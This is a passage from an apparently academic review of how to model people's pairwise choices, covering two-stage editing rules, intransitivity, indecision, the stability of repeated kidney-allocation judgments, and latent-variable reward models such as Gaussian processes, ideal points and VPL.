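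In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had AI agents propose theories of choice, design online experiments to distinguish between them, and revise whichever theory did worse. Participants chose between products that several experts had rated, knowing how reliable each expert was. When ratings were 0 or 1, the best theory after ten experiments with 250 people in total was a weighted sum in which each expert's weight is their reliability raised to a power that varies from person to person. A power of 0 makes all weights equal, so the person simply counts favourable ratings. A power of 1 uses the reliabilities as they are. With a high enough power, the choice follows the most reliable expert who rated the products differently. For four experts with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a power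 of 5 is high enough.

This theory predicted how often people chose each option in an older study, which the agents had not used, with a mean squared error of 0.038. The error was 0.054 for using the stated reliabilities, 0.076 for following the best expert and 0.078 for counting. So three supposedly different strategies can all be weighted sums with different weights, at least when the features are yes-or-no.

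Plain weights did less well when ratings used a longer scale. The agents arrived at a theory of diminishing returns, in which a rise from 0 to 1 counts for more than a rise from 4 to 5. The researchers tested it on new people with preregistered predictions. Some questions compared, for example, a product that two experts rated 1 and 4 with one they rated 0 and 5. If the experts count equally, plain weights imply indifference, but adding the square roots of the ratings gives the first product 3 and the second 2.24. Across such questions, 100 participants chose the product whose advantage was at the low end of the scale 58 per cent of the time, where plain weights predicted 50. Raising all the ratings by the same amount weakened preferences by only 2.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval −0.3 to 6.1).

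The curvature therefore seems real but modest, and its shape is uncertain. A rival theory, in which people only check whether each rating passes a threshold, fitted the earlier experiments equally well, and the follow-up did not test it. The participants also judged products from experts' ratings whose reliability was stated, and people weighing their own tastes may behave differently.

### Editing each feature, then comparing

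Cousins and colleagues build thresholds and diminishing returns into the model instead of asking the analyst to guess them. In the first of two stages, an editing rule hⱼ turns the value of attribute j into a number of points. It can be a straight line, a step, a curve that flattens out, or zero everywhere if the person ignores the attribute. In the second stage, a comparison rule adds up the points and compares the totals:

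P(A over B) = σ(Σⱼ hⱼ(x_Aj) − Σⱼ hⱼ(x_Bj))

The researchers derive this form from axioms about choice probabilities. The first is complementarity, introduced in the opening section. The table lists the others and two optional assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| weak transitivity | the probabilities for A against B and for B against C determine the one for A against C, in a continuous way | with complementarity and codomain span, one score per option and an S-shaped curve σ |
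| codomain span | for any option and any probability between 0 and 1, some other option produces that probability | makes the previous result possible |
| noninteractive compositionality | the effects of two separate changes determine the effect of making both | a score that is a sum of separate editing rules |
| conditionally interactive compositionality | the same, except that some attributes may set the conditions for others | editing rules that change with those conditions |
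| linearity (optional) | each editing rule is a straight line | ordinary per-user weights |
| monotonicity (optional) | more of an attribute never hurts | editing rules that never fall |

If σ is the logistic curve, someone who prefers A to B and B to C, each with probability 0.7, must prefer A to C with probability 0.84. The first three axioms allow other S-shaped curves, including Thurstone's. The logistic curve follows if choices among three or more options also obey Luce's axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on the other options available.

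Together with complementarity and codomain span, weak transitivity rules out anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The rule "ignore small differences" can produce that pattern, so the two-stage model cannot represent this rule, which was one of the most common heuristics in the interviews. Codomain span can't hold in the kidney studies, because their attributes take only three to five values. In those studies, the formula is a modelling assumption and not a consequence of the axioms.

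With so few values, each editing rule is a short list of points. The researchers required the points to keep rising or keep falling, and for real participants they let one attribute, chosen by cross-validation, set the conditions for the rest. They fitted every model separately to each person, using 70 per cent of that person's choices. The 15 real participants in one study had made about 383 usable choices each, and the 40 in the other about 330. The five simulated people made 1,000 choices each, using rules taken from the interviews.

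| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| smooth curve for each attribute | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| small neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The table shows average held-out accuracies. For the real participants, plain weights were within one percentage point of the two-stage model and more accurate than every more flexible standard method in the table.

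The two-stage model did better than the other methods on the simulated people, which shows that it can find thresholds and curves when they exist, but the researchers had given most of these people rules that suited it. The exception was a simulated person who counted the attributes in each patient's favour, and the model did no better than the other methods on that person. This is probably because the model adds up separate points for each attribute, and such a sum can't ignore how far ahead one patient is on an attribute with three or more values.

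### Good predictions, wrong reasons

These results could mean that a linear model is good enough. Many pairs are easy for any sensible model. If two patients are drawn at random and differ on four attributes with three equally likely values, one is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one in 37 per cent of pairs. If the person ignores one attribute, the figure is 52 per cent. Any weights with the right signs predict the choice correctly in those pairs, and a threshold changes which patient the person prefers in only some of the others.

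The other reading is that accuracy on random pairs is the wrong test. For example, for a participant whom Cousins and colleagues call P4, the two-stage model reached an accuracy of 0.78, logistic regression 0.76 and a decision tree 0.70. In the logistic regression, dependents and drinking mattered most and past crimes hardly at all. The same was true in the two-stage model, but there having one dependent instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one, and years of life gained counted only for patients without dependents. If the two-stage model is right, the logistic regression weights misdescribe P4's reasons and would mislead a hospital comparing two parents who differ mainly in how long they would live.

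But a gap of two percentage points is smaller than the four to five points of variation between random splits of P4's data. Nobody asked P4 whether the description was correct, and a flexible model can find a threshold in noise. The researchers call for studies with users. The accuracy results therefore support using plain weights to predict ordinary choices, but they don't justify using either model to tell someone how they decide.

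Asking people for their reasons would provide more direct evidence. Peng and colleagues ask which features mattered in each comparison. If someone chose a mushroom for its colour and shape, their method treats physical weight as irrelevant, swaps the two mushrooms' weights and adds the new pair to the data with the same answer. The method still needs preferences that divide into features. The researchers acknowledge that a person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

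### Importance that depends on the situation

A robot arm may pass close to a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) argues that the owner's desire for safety is the same in both situations and only the importance of distance changes, though the owner's choices might look like a change in preferences. The paper replaces distance with a "calibrated" feature, computed from the distance and the rest of the situation. A simple version is closeness multiplied by heat, which is zero when the stove is off. The score is still a weighted sum, and the person's weights stay fixed. If heat is the same for both options, choices between them cannot reveal a weight for heat alone, as with Ana's age, but they can reveal one for heat multiplied by closeness.

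To learn such features, the robot shows a person two situations and asks in which one it better keeps, for example, a safe distance from the stove. The person can also answer that the two are equal. In simulations, the method then needed about a tenth as many ordinary preference questions as methods that learned the effects of context indirectly. However, every method had first received 100 training questions, or 300 when three features depended on context. When only one feature did, the calibrated method also started with that feature already identified. Its advantage was smaller when all three features depended on context.

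Twelve people then taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect the utensil's distance from the stove. They rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than plain distance, with little improvement after 50 questions per feature. For the distance from a person, six of the 12 wanted roughly the same pattern, while the other six wanted five different variations. So the features themselves may need to be personal, which would make them harder to share between users.

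### Importance that depends on the pair

No feature of a single option can represent a rule that depends on which two options the person sees. One interviewee looked first at the years of life gained, and at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within four years, and there are three patients:

- X gains 10 years and has two dependents.
- Y gains 13 years and has one.
- Z gains 16 years and has none.

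The person prefers X to Y and Y to Z because the years in each pair are close and the first patient has more dependents. But they prefer Z to X because a six-year difference is not close. Such a cycle is called intransitive. Any set of scores ranks the three patients, so it must get at least one pair wrong.

Two other simple rules also produce cycles. Suppose three patients have the values (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2) on three equally important attributes, where higher is better. With equal weights, each patient scores 3 points.

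| Pair | Lead of the first patient on each attribute | Choice by counting advantages | Choice by the largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 1, 0) against B (0, 2, 1) | +2, −1, −1 | B | A |
| B (0, 2, 1) against C (1, 0, 2) | −1, +2, −1 | C | B |
| C (1, 0, 2) against A (2, 1, 0) | −1, −1, +2 | A | C |

Both rules go round in a circle, in opposite directions, while the weighted sum predicts a coin toss every time.

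Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, turn the rule in the last column into a model that can be fitted to choices. The model assumes that people compare each pair using only the t features on which the options differ most. It sets the other differences to zero and then uses ordinary logistic regression, so the fitting problem is still convex even though the predicted choices can be intransitive. But each comparison gives information about fewer weights. According to the paper's bounds, ignoring constants, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly as d·log(d) for d features when people use all of them, and as d²·log(d) when people use one feature per pair, even if each feature is used equally often.

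The researchers fitted the model to 5,150 judgments of which of two American electoral districts was more compact, and tested it on separate data in which people had ranked several districts at once. In one triplet, district A beat B every time, B beat C 67 per cent of the time, and A beat C 70 per cent of the time. A Bradley-Terry model with one score per district would require A to beat C at least as often as it beat B. This requirement, called strong transitivity, failed in 17 of 48 comparable triplets. In three of those 17, the first district beat the third less often than it beat the second, and less often than the second beat the third, but none of the triplets formed a cycle.

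This does not show that any individual was inconsistent, because the percentages pool many people. They would be the same if 67 per cent of people ranked the districts A, B, C, 3 per cent ranked them A, C, B, and 30 per cent ranked them C, A, B. The political scientists who collected the data found broad agreement on how to rank districts, which makes this explanation less likely, but only repeated choices by the same people could rule it out.

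On six of seven test sets, the salience model's ranking of the districts was closer to people's rankings than the plain-weights model's ranking was, sometimes by a wide margin. The two models were about equally accurate on comparisons of shoes. Both used one set of weights for everybody, so these results don't show how much salience would add if each person had their own weights.

### Preferences about the whole pattern of decisions

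Some people care about how benefits are spread over many decisions, which a choice between two patients cannot show. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example with two goods and two recipients, a relative and a stranger. Suppose a person mainly wants each recipient to get one good, but also slightly favours the relative. They are asked who should get the first good without being told who will get the second. Equality favours the relative if the second good will go to the stranger, and the stranger if it will go to the relative. These two considerations cancel out, so the answers reflect only the slight preference for the relative. A model fitted to those answers then gives the relative both goods.

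Flanigan and Si prove that no method limited to such questions can recover the weight on equality in this case, however many answers it has, assuming that people treat the possible decisions elsewhere symmetrically. The answers can also mislead a model. Someone who wants one recipient to get slightly more than half of the goods will lean towards that recipient in every question, so a model that treats each question separately may give that recipient everything.

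If the options were whole allocation policies instead of individual patients, each recipient's share would be an ordinary feature with its own weight. Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly for their priorities and using the answers to interpret their comparisons, though they leave the formal details to future work.

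## What do forced choices leave out?

Every comparison so far has allowed only two answers. People have to pick one option whether they strongly prefer it, are torn between the two, or don't care. The resulting data look the same in all three cases, and a program fits weights to them in the same way. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases with two kinds of study, one that repeats the question on another day and one that offers a third answer.

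### Asking the same question again

Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 comparisons per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their attributes to make the repeats harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. They also discarded any session with a failed attention check.

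Three of the repeated pairs were meant to be uncontroversial and three controversial. The table gives the results of Study Two, in per cent.

| Pair | Choices that went to the more popular patient, all participants together | How often a person gave their own usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| three uncontroversial pairs | 99.2–99.7 | 99.0–99.6 |
| first controversial pair | 63.2 | 85.8 |
| second controversial pair | 52.9 | 86.4 |
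| third controversial pair | 71.9 | 87.9 |

In the second controversial pair, one patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited longer. The other would gain 20 years and could work more hours afterwards, but was obese. The participants split almost evenly between the two, but the average person stuck to one answer 86 per cent of the time. A model that makes the same prediction for everybody can be right about this pair at most 53 per cent of the time, which leaves a lot of variation between people for per-user weights to explain.

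Still, only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the second controversial pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. The program also asked them to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2 per cent of the time. The number of attributes to compare wasn't the reason either, since people repeated their answer 99 per cent of the time on an uncontroversial pair that differed on all five attributes, as the controversial pairs did.

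The closeness of the scores explains more. On the controversial pairs, people's answers were less stable when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the score gap). The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern, but the test is partly circular because the repeated answers were also used to fit the weights, so wavering on a pair pulls its two scores together. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, fitted the weights only to other pairs and found the same relationship.

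### A ceiling on accuracy

If Ana picks the same patient from a pair 86 per cent of the time, no model can predict her choice for that pair more accurately than that. Better features or more data can't raise this limit unless they explain why she answers differently on different days. The true limit is probably a little lower than the measured stability, because the researchers identified each person's usual answer after seeing all the answers. Somebody who answered the same question 20 times by tossing a coin would appear to be 59 per cent stable on average.

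The ceiling on predictive accuracy is higher for easy pairs. Average stability across all six repeated pairs in Study Two was 93 per cent. The logistic regressions that Cousins and colleagues later fitted to individual participants in that study reached a held-out accuracy of 89 per cent. This suggests that even a perfect model could gain only a few percentage points, although six hand-picked pairs are a rough guide to the other pairs.

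With only two answers to each question, the ceiling on a model's accuracy is harder to determine. Someone who picks A with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 for p = 0.8. If p is 0.8 for every pair, the ceiling is 80 per cent. A person who is certain about 36 per cent of pairs and tosses a coin for the rest also repeats 68 per cent of their answers, but their ceiling is only 68 per cent. An agreement of 68 per cent between two occasions is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 68 to 80 per cent.

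This is the figure in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users. Participants compared two answers to a question of their own, one written with access to their stored memories and one without. Ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later.

| First judgment | Preferred the same answer three days later | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
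| "slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 59–71% |
| "much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 74–85% |
| all | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 68–80% |

The sample is small, and answering "about the same" the second time would have counted as a change. Even so, people seem to repeat a mild preference between two chatbot answers only a little more often than a coin toss would repeat its result. The researchers tested their prediction model only on the strong preferences, where it was right 72.8 per cent of the time.

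Disagreement between people also limits how accurately a shared model can predict their choices, but the rate at which two people agree isn't a strict upper bound. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. The paper treats that figure as a practical upper bound for a model trained on their judgments. But if 80 per cent of experts prefer A, two experts chosen at random agree 68 per cent of the time, while a model that always predicts A is right 80 per cent of the time. The bound also doesn't apply to a model with per-user weights, which can learn that one expert reliably disagrees with another.

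### How much do people agree with themselves?

Boerstler and colleagues compared logistic models fitted to different people's choices, and also models fitted to the same person's choices in separate sessions. The table gives the percentage of possible pairs in Study Two on which two models made the same prediction.

| Models compared | Average agreement | Lowest–highest |
|---|---|---|
| two sessions of the same person | 82.7 | 67.2–90.0 |
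| two different people | 77.7 | 53.4–96.5 |
| two sessions of a simulated rule that never varies | 89.3 | 83.5–90.9 |

People's measured agreement with themselves is only 5 percentage points higher than their agreement with strangers, which the researchers call surprising. The comparison is uneven, though, because each within-person model used one session of 60 answers, while each between-person model used all of a participant's sessions, at least 300 answers. Models fitted to fewer answers contain more error and so agree less, even when they describe the same person.

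A rough correction assumes that a single-session model makes the same predictions as the same person's all-session model, except that each prediction flips at random with a fixed probability. For two single-session models of the same person to agree 82.7 per cent of the time, that probability must be a little under 10 per cent. Single-session models of two different people would then agree about 68 per cent of the time, which makes the gap 15 points instead of 5. The flips probably cluster among close pairs, where people disagree anyway, so the true gap should be between 5 and 15 points, which means people are more individual than the table suggests.

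The researchers concluded from the other gap, between 82.7 and 89.3 per cent, that participants change how they decide from one session to the next. Some of them may, but noise would have a similar effect. A person with constant weights who wavers on close pairs gives different answers in each session, so the fitted weights differ too. The simulated rule had no noise, so the gap combines noise with any real change in how participants decide.

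Comparing sessions over time helps to separate noise from drifting weights. Noise should reduce agreement equally between any two sessions, whereas drift should reduce it more between sessions further apart. Keswani and colleagues tested this with 404 people who each completed three to five valid sessions. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was only −0.12, so the weights seem to drift only slightly over two weeks.

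For people with stable answers, the fitted models tended to become simpler over time, relying more on whichever attribute already mattered most. These people may have grown tired and started to take shortcuts, or worked out what they cared about. An AI system should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which it was.

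Instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers split participants at the median on two measures, how often they repeated their answers and how well the models from their different sessions agreed. A neural network trained separately on each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Much of that difference is unavoidable, since variable answers are hard to predict even with the right weights. But the unstable group's weights also went out of date. In three of four tests, errors for this group became more frequent as more questions passed after training.

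Outside moral questions, many inconsistencies may come from ordinary causes such as careless reading, rather than from unstable preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for people in the PRISM data who had rated an identical chatbot answer more than once. One person gave the same reply 87 once and 54 another time. Another gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt, and had probably not read it properly when they gave it 47. The paper classed only one of the inconsistencies it examined, or 2 per cent, as a genuinely unstable preference.

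### When people may decline to choose

In *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2021), 60 participants had to choose between two kidney patients in each of 15 questions. Another 62 answered the same questions but could also "flip a coin", which they did in 30 per cent of their answers.

When people were forced to choose, the more popular patient in each pair received 83 per cent of the votes. In the other group, which could flip a coin instead, that share is 89 per cent if the flips are ignored and 77 per cent if they are split equally. Both methods assume that people flip only when they have no leaning. To match the forced result, about 71 per cent of the flips would have to go to the more popular patient, so the people who flipped probably did have a leaning but preferred not to act on it.

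One of the paper's examples shows how forcing a choice can distort a weight. Two patients are identical, except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people have to choose, they overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most choose to flip a coin if they can. Suppose someone picks the lighter drinker nine times out of ten. The Bradley-Terry model then gives each weekly drink a weight of 2.2 points, so a difference of ten drinks is worth 22 points, enough to outweigh almost anything else. But this person may have used the drink only because the patients differed in no other way.

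McElfresh and colleagues modelled five possible reasons for declining to choose. Each option has a score u, a weighted sum of its features, and each possible answer (A, B or neither) has a score S. The probability of an answer is e^S divided by the sum of e^S over all three answers. The models also use a threshold λ, which varies between people.

| A person declines when | S for choosing A | S for declining |
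|---|---|---|
| the options are about equally good | u(A) − u(B) | λ |
| the options are very unequal | u(A) − u(B) | twice the size of the gap, minus λ |
| both options are bad | u(A) | λ |
| both options are good | u(A) | twice the lower of the two scores, minus λ |
| neither option is better on every feature | A's smallest lead on any feature | λ |

In the first model with λ = 1, a person declines with probability 0.58 when the scores are equal, 0.47 when they differ by 1 and 0.12 when they differ by 3. In the third and fourth models, if Ana tends to decline when both answers are bad, her refusals give some information about how good the answers are, which forced choices cannot provide.

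The researchers gave 40 random comparisons to each of 132 people who could decline to choose and 132 who could not. They fitted each model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. No single reason for declining suited everyone: of the 106 people who declined at least once, the first model fitted best for 29 and the fourth for 22, while a small neural network fitted best for 30 but did badly on many of the others. For the median person, the first model gave a typical answer a probability of 0.43, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary logistic model.

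The advantage was larger in the forced group, at 0.63 against 0.58. For this group, the models assume that people who would have declined to choose will try again until they reach a choice, or pick at random. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that indecision models describe even forced choices more accurately. A simpler explanation may be that each weight had to lie between −1 and 1, which limits how consistent the predicted choices can be. The first two models count the gap between the options twice, once in A's favour and once against B, so they can represent people who choose more consistently. The third and fourth models count it once, and they did no better than the ordinary model.

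### Torn or indifferent

People may also decline to choose for opposite reasons. Flanigan and Si give two examples that have no obvious answer. In the first, a runaway trolley can hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and nobody cares which. In the second, it can hit either your mother or a thousand strangers, and the choice is a conflict because you care enormously about both.

Flanigan and Si represent a person by several priorities, such as saving the most people or protecting family, with weights that add up to one. They total the arguments for A and the arguments for B separately before comparing them. If the sum of the two totals is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the sum is above it but the gap between the totals, as a fraction of the sum, is below a second threshold, the person is in conflict. The three cases below set both thresholds at 0.25 and include the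 prediction of a Bradley-Terry model that multiplies the gap by 10.

| Total for A | Total for B | Sum | Gap | State | Bradley-Terry probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | conflict | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | indifference | 0.62 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 | prefers A | 0.92 |

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap, so it treats the first two people identically.

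There is some evidence that people do feel torn. Flanigan and Si reexamined the 20 interviews about kidney patients described in the previous section for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and in 8 of those the signs appeared in two or all three of the pairs discussed. However, the interviewers had picked difficult pairs, so indecision is probably less common in ordinary questions.

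### What a score assumes

Flanigan and Si prove that models which give each option a single score and compare scores with noise, including Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model, are equivalent to a restricted version of their priority model. In that version, both thresholds are zero, so the person always leans one way, and every priority is separable, meaning that its result for one case never depends on what happens in other cases. Any score model can be rewritten as a priority model that meets these conditions, and vice versa, with the same answer probabilities and the same best decision rule.

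Many ordinary ideas of fairness aren't separable. Equal treatment requires the same decision for two patients who differ only in, say, ethnicity, so it concerns pairs of decisions. Proportionality concerns shares, as when someone wants one kidney in five to go to patients over 60. No single choice between an older and a younger patient can express this. Always choosing the younger patient leaves older patients with no share, while choosing the older one a fifth of the time makes the person look 80 per cent stable, like a slightly erratic participant in the kidney studies. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the younger patient a lead of 1.39 points, so a system that always picks the higher score never gives the kidney to the older patient.

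In the previous section's example of two goods, a relative and a stranger, answers about single goods revealed nothing about the person's wish for equality. Flanigan and Si prove a more general result. If a priority supports both options equally once all possible decisions elsewhere are taken together, removing it changes only how noisy the person's answers appear, so weights of 0 and 0.99 fit equally well. Suppose the person in the example has a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on helping the relative. One good each is then worth 0.95 to them, both goods for the relative 0.10, and both for the stranger 0. The fitted model recommends giving both goods to the relative.

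### Does ordinary noise already cover close calls?

Defenders of the Bradley-Terry model have a reasonable reply to the worry about indecision, though not to the one about fairness. The model already predicts that people will waver when two scores are close, so an undecided person may just have a small score gap. The kidney studies support this, because answers were less stable when the scores were closer. The coin-flip experiment is also compatible with it, since people who would rather have flipped the coin still seemed to lean one way when forced to choose.

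In Flanigan and Si's simulations, much depends on how undecided people answer. A program learned the weights that 40 simulated people placed on five features, choosing its questions as it went and assuming the Bradley-Terry model throughout. When undecided people answered as that model predicts, the program recovered their weights with negligible error. In the other conditions, people who were indifferent or torn chose in some other way. The loss is the share of the available value missed by using the learned weights to choose among five options.

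| How an undecided person answers | Average loss | Loss in the worst possible case |
|---|---|---|
| tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| follows their most important feature that clearly favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| picks the option most similar to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Even choices made by coin toss distort the estimated weights, because people in conflict can have a large score gap. If the two totals add up to 0.8, a gap of up to 0.2 still counts as conflict. Under the Bradley-Terry model in the simulation, someone with that gap would pick the better option 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Across the three conditions, the error in the estimated weights was 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error, but most decisions were still nearly right. The reply therefore holds up fairly well for a system that only has to make good choices on average,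 but less well if someone wants to read the weights as a statement of what matters to a person, or if a rare bad decision would be very harmful.

Letting people report indecision worked much better in the simulations. The next results are from simulations with both thresholds set higher, at 0.4. The error in the weights can be at most 2.

| What happens when a person is undecided | Error in the weights after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
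|---|---|---|
| they choose as Bradley-Terry predicts | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| they decline, and the program discards the question | 0.34 | 1.8% |
| they decline, and the program learns from it | 0.014 | 0.03% |

A choice between two options shows only which one a person prefers, but a refusal to choose can show that they value the two almost equally, which narrows down their feature weights much more. Discarding refusals was worse than forcing an answer. Asking people whether they were torn or indifferent added almost nothing to a plain "can't decide".

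These gains are probably too optimistic. The simulated people make mistakes when they choose but never when they report indifference, so the program can fully rely on those reports. With the features spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.4, they are also indifferent about well over half of random pairs. By comparison, McElfresh and colleagues' participants flipped the coin 30 per cent of the time, and people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged two chatbot answers "about the same" 18 per cent of the time. Flanigan and Si add that real people may decline just to avoid the effort of deciding. Yet 26 of the 132 people whom McElfresh and colleagues allowed to decline never did so in 40 questions.

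## What do richer latent-variable models add?

Per-user weights describe Ana by a short list of numbers, one for each feature. Other latent-variable models describe her by some different unobserved quantity z, such as a type, a curve or a point in space, and give each option x a score r(x, z). The choice rule stays the same:

P(A over B) = σ(r(x_A, z) − r(x_B, z))

Per-user weights are the special case of a latent-variable model where r(x, z) = z·φ(x), with z the user's weights and φ(x) the list of features. Richer models relax the bell-curve prior over people or the weighted sum, or infer z from a person's choices in a different way. Several of them are per-user weights in another form.

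### Sorting people into types

A latent-class model assumes that everybody belongs to one of K types, and that people of the same type have the same weights. If type k has weights wₖ and makes up a share πₖ of the population, the probability of all of one person's choices is

Σₖ πₖ Πᵢ σ(wₖ·dᵢ)

where dᵢ is again the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. Fitting software usually alternates between two steps. It calculates how probable it is that each person belongs to each type, then refits each type's weights to everyone's choices, counting people in proportion to those probabilities. With four types and five features, the model has 23 numbers to estimate for the whole population. Separate weights for 1,000 people would need 5,000.

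Bayes' rule turns a new user's choices into a probability for each type, so the model needs no fitting for that user. In the earlier example, where half the population had a weight of 2 on brevity and the other half −2, two choices were enough to place Ana in the first group with 98 per cent probability.

But a two-type model can't represent people who fall between the types. Suppose that someone who doesn't care about length picks the shorter answer in 11 of 20 pairs. The two-type model gives them a 98 per cent probability of being the type that loves brevity, and predicts that they will pick the shorter answer 87 per cent of the time. Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives them a weight of 0.17, and predicts that they will pick it 54 per cent of the time. More types would help, but each one needs enough people to estimate its weights.

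### Scores that follow any smooth curve

A weighted sum can describe a taste for medium-length answers only if one of its features has the right shape. In 2005, Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani applied Gaussian processes to pairwise choices, which removes the need to guess that shape. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves. The analyst specifies only how closely the scores of two options should agree, through a function called a kernel. A common choice is

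k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly the agreement fades with distance. Per-user weights are a special case here too. The kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′/λ gives exactly the weighted sum with a ridge prior.

Suppose Ana picks a 200-word answer over a 100-word one, and also over a 300-word one. If the model has a single weight on length, the two choices cancel out and the estimated weight is zero. A Gaussian process with length scale ℓ = 100 words and the logistic choice rule instead fits a curve with a small peak at 200 words. The most probable curve gives Ana a 0.57 probability of choosing 200 words over 100 again. After ten choices of each kind, that probability rises to 0.80, while the single-weight model still predicts 0.50.

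This freedom requires more data. Under the same kernel, the scores of two answers that differ in length by 300 words have a correlation of only 0.01, so the program can learn almost nothing about long answers from choices between short ones. A linear model would extrapolate from short answers to long ones, rightly or wrongly. The problem grows quickly with the number of attributes, as it does when every possible patient gets a separate score. Exact computation also becomes slow, since its running time grows with the cube of the number of options.

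With one Gaussian process per person, every newcomer starts from nothing. Later models therefore share curves between people. Khan, Ko and Seeger combined Gaussian processes with shared factors in 2014, and Simpson and Gurevych used a similar design for crowds of annotators in 2020. In Simpson and Gurevych's version, person u's score has roughly the form

t(x) + Σₖ wᵤₖ vₖ(x)

where t is a consensus curve and the vₖ are further curves that everyone shares. Each person is again a list of weights on learned features, and a newcomer needs only their own list. The Gaussian processes keep the features smooth and carry the uncertainty about them into the predictions.

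### Ideal points

An ideal-point model puts people and options in the same space, and assumes that each person prefers whatever is closest to their own point z. With one dimension and squared distance, the score is

−(x − z)² = −x² + 2zx − z²

The last term is the same for every option, so it cancels out of every comparison. This leaves a weighted sum of two features, x and x². The weight on x is 2z, which differs between people, and the weight on x² is −1 for everybody. If Ana's ideal length is 200 words and x counts hundreds of words, her weights are 4 and −1. Answers of 100, 200 and 300 words then score 3, 4 and 3.

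For two lengths a and b, with a shorter than b and midpoint m, a's score minus b's is 2(b − a)(m − z). Asking Ana to choose between 100 and 300 words therefore amounts to asking whether her ideal length, z, is below or above 200. If people also differ in how much length matters to them, the score becomes −c(x − z)², and the weights on x and x², 2cz and −c, both vary from person to person.

Nothing changes when a network learns the space. If it places answer x at the point f(x), then

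−|f(x) − z|² = 2z·f(x) − |f(x)|² − |z|²

This is a learned-feature model with personal weights 2z and one extra feature, |f(x)|², that has the same weight for everyone. Some versions replace distance with the cosine of the angle between f(x) and z, which is also a weighted sum, with features f(x)/|f(x)| and weights z/|z|.

PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, applies ideal points to language models. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as giving each user a set of proportions over a few shared prototypes. If a person's point is a mixture of two prototypes, z = ap + (1 − a)q, then only the proportion a differs between users, and the model has a single per-user weight on the feature 2(p − q)·f(x). A few choices can be enough to estimate that weight, but the model can't represent anyone whose point lies off the line between p and q.

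### An encoder in place of fitting

Variational preference learning, or VPL, moves further from a weighted sum. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, build it from two networks:

1. A language model turns each answer, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers called an embedding.
2. An encoder network reads the embeddings of the pairs a person has judged, along with their choices, and outputs a bell curve for each component of z.
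3. A second network takes a new answer's embedding and a z drawn from those bell curves, and returns a score.

Training adjusts both networks to maximise

average of log σ(r(x_A, z) − r(x_B, z)) − β × KL

where A is the answer the person chose. KL measures how far the encoder's bell curves are from a standard prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and β sets the strength of this penalty. A newcomer answers two to eight questions, and the encoder computes z in one pass. The spread of the bell curves can also guide the choice of questions. In simulated robot tasks, questions chosen this way matched the performance of random ones with half as many answers.

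Poddar and colleagues found that the scores for different values of z had very different scales. For robot training, they therefore replaced each score with that option's average probability of beating other options.

If the second network only multiplied z by a list of features, VPL would be a per-user weights model that estimates the weights with an encoder instead of logistic regression. VPL therefore makes two separate additions to that model, a score that can depend non-linearly on z and an encoder that learns from many people how to turn choices into z.

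### When the network ignores the person

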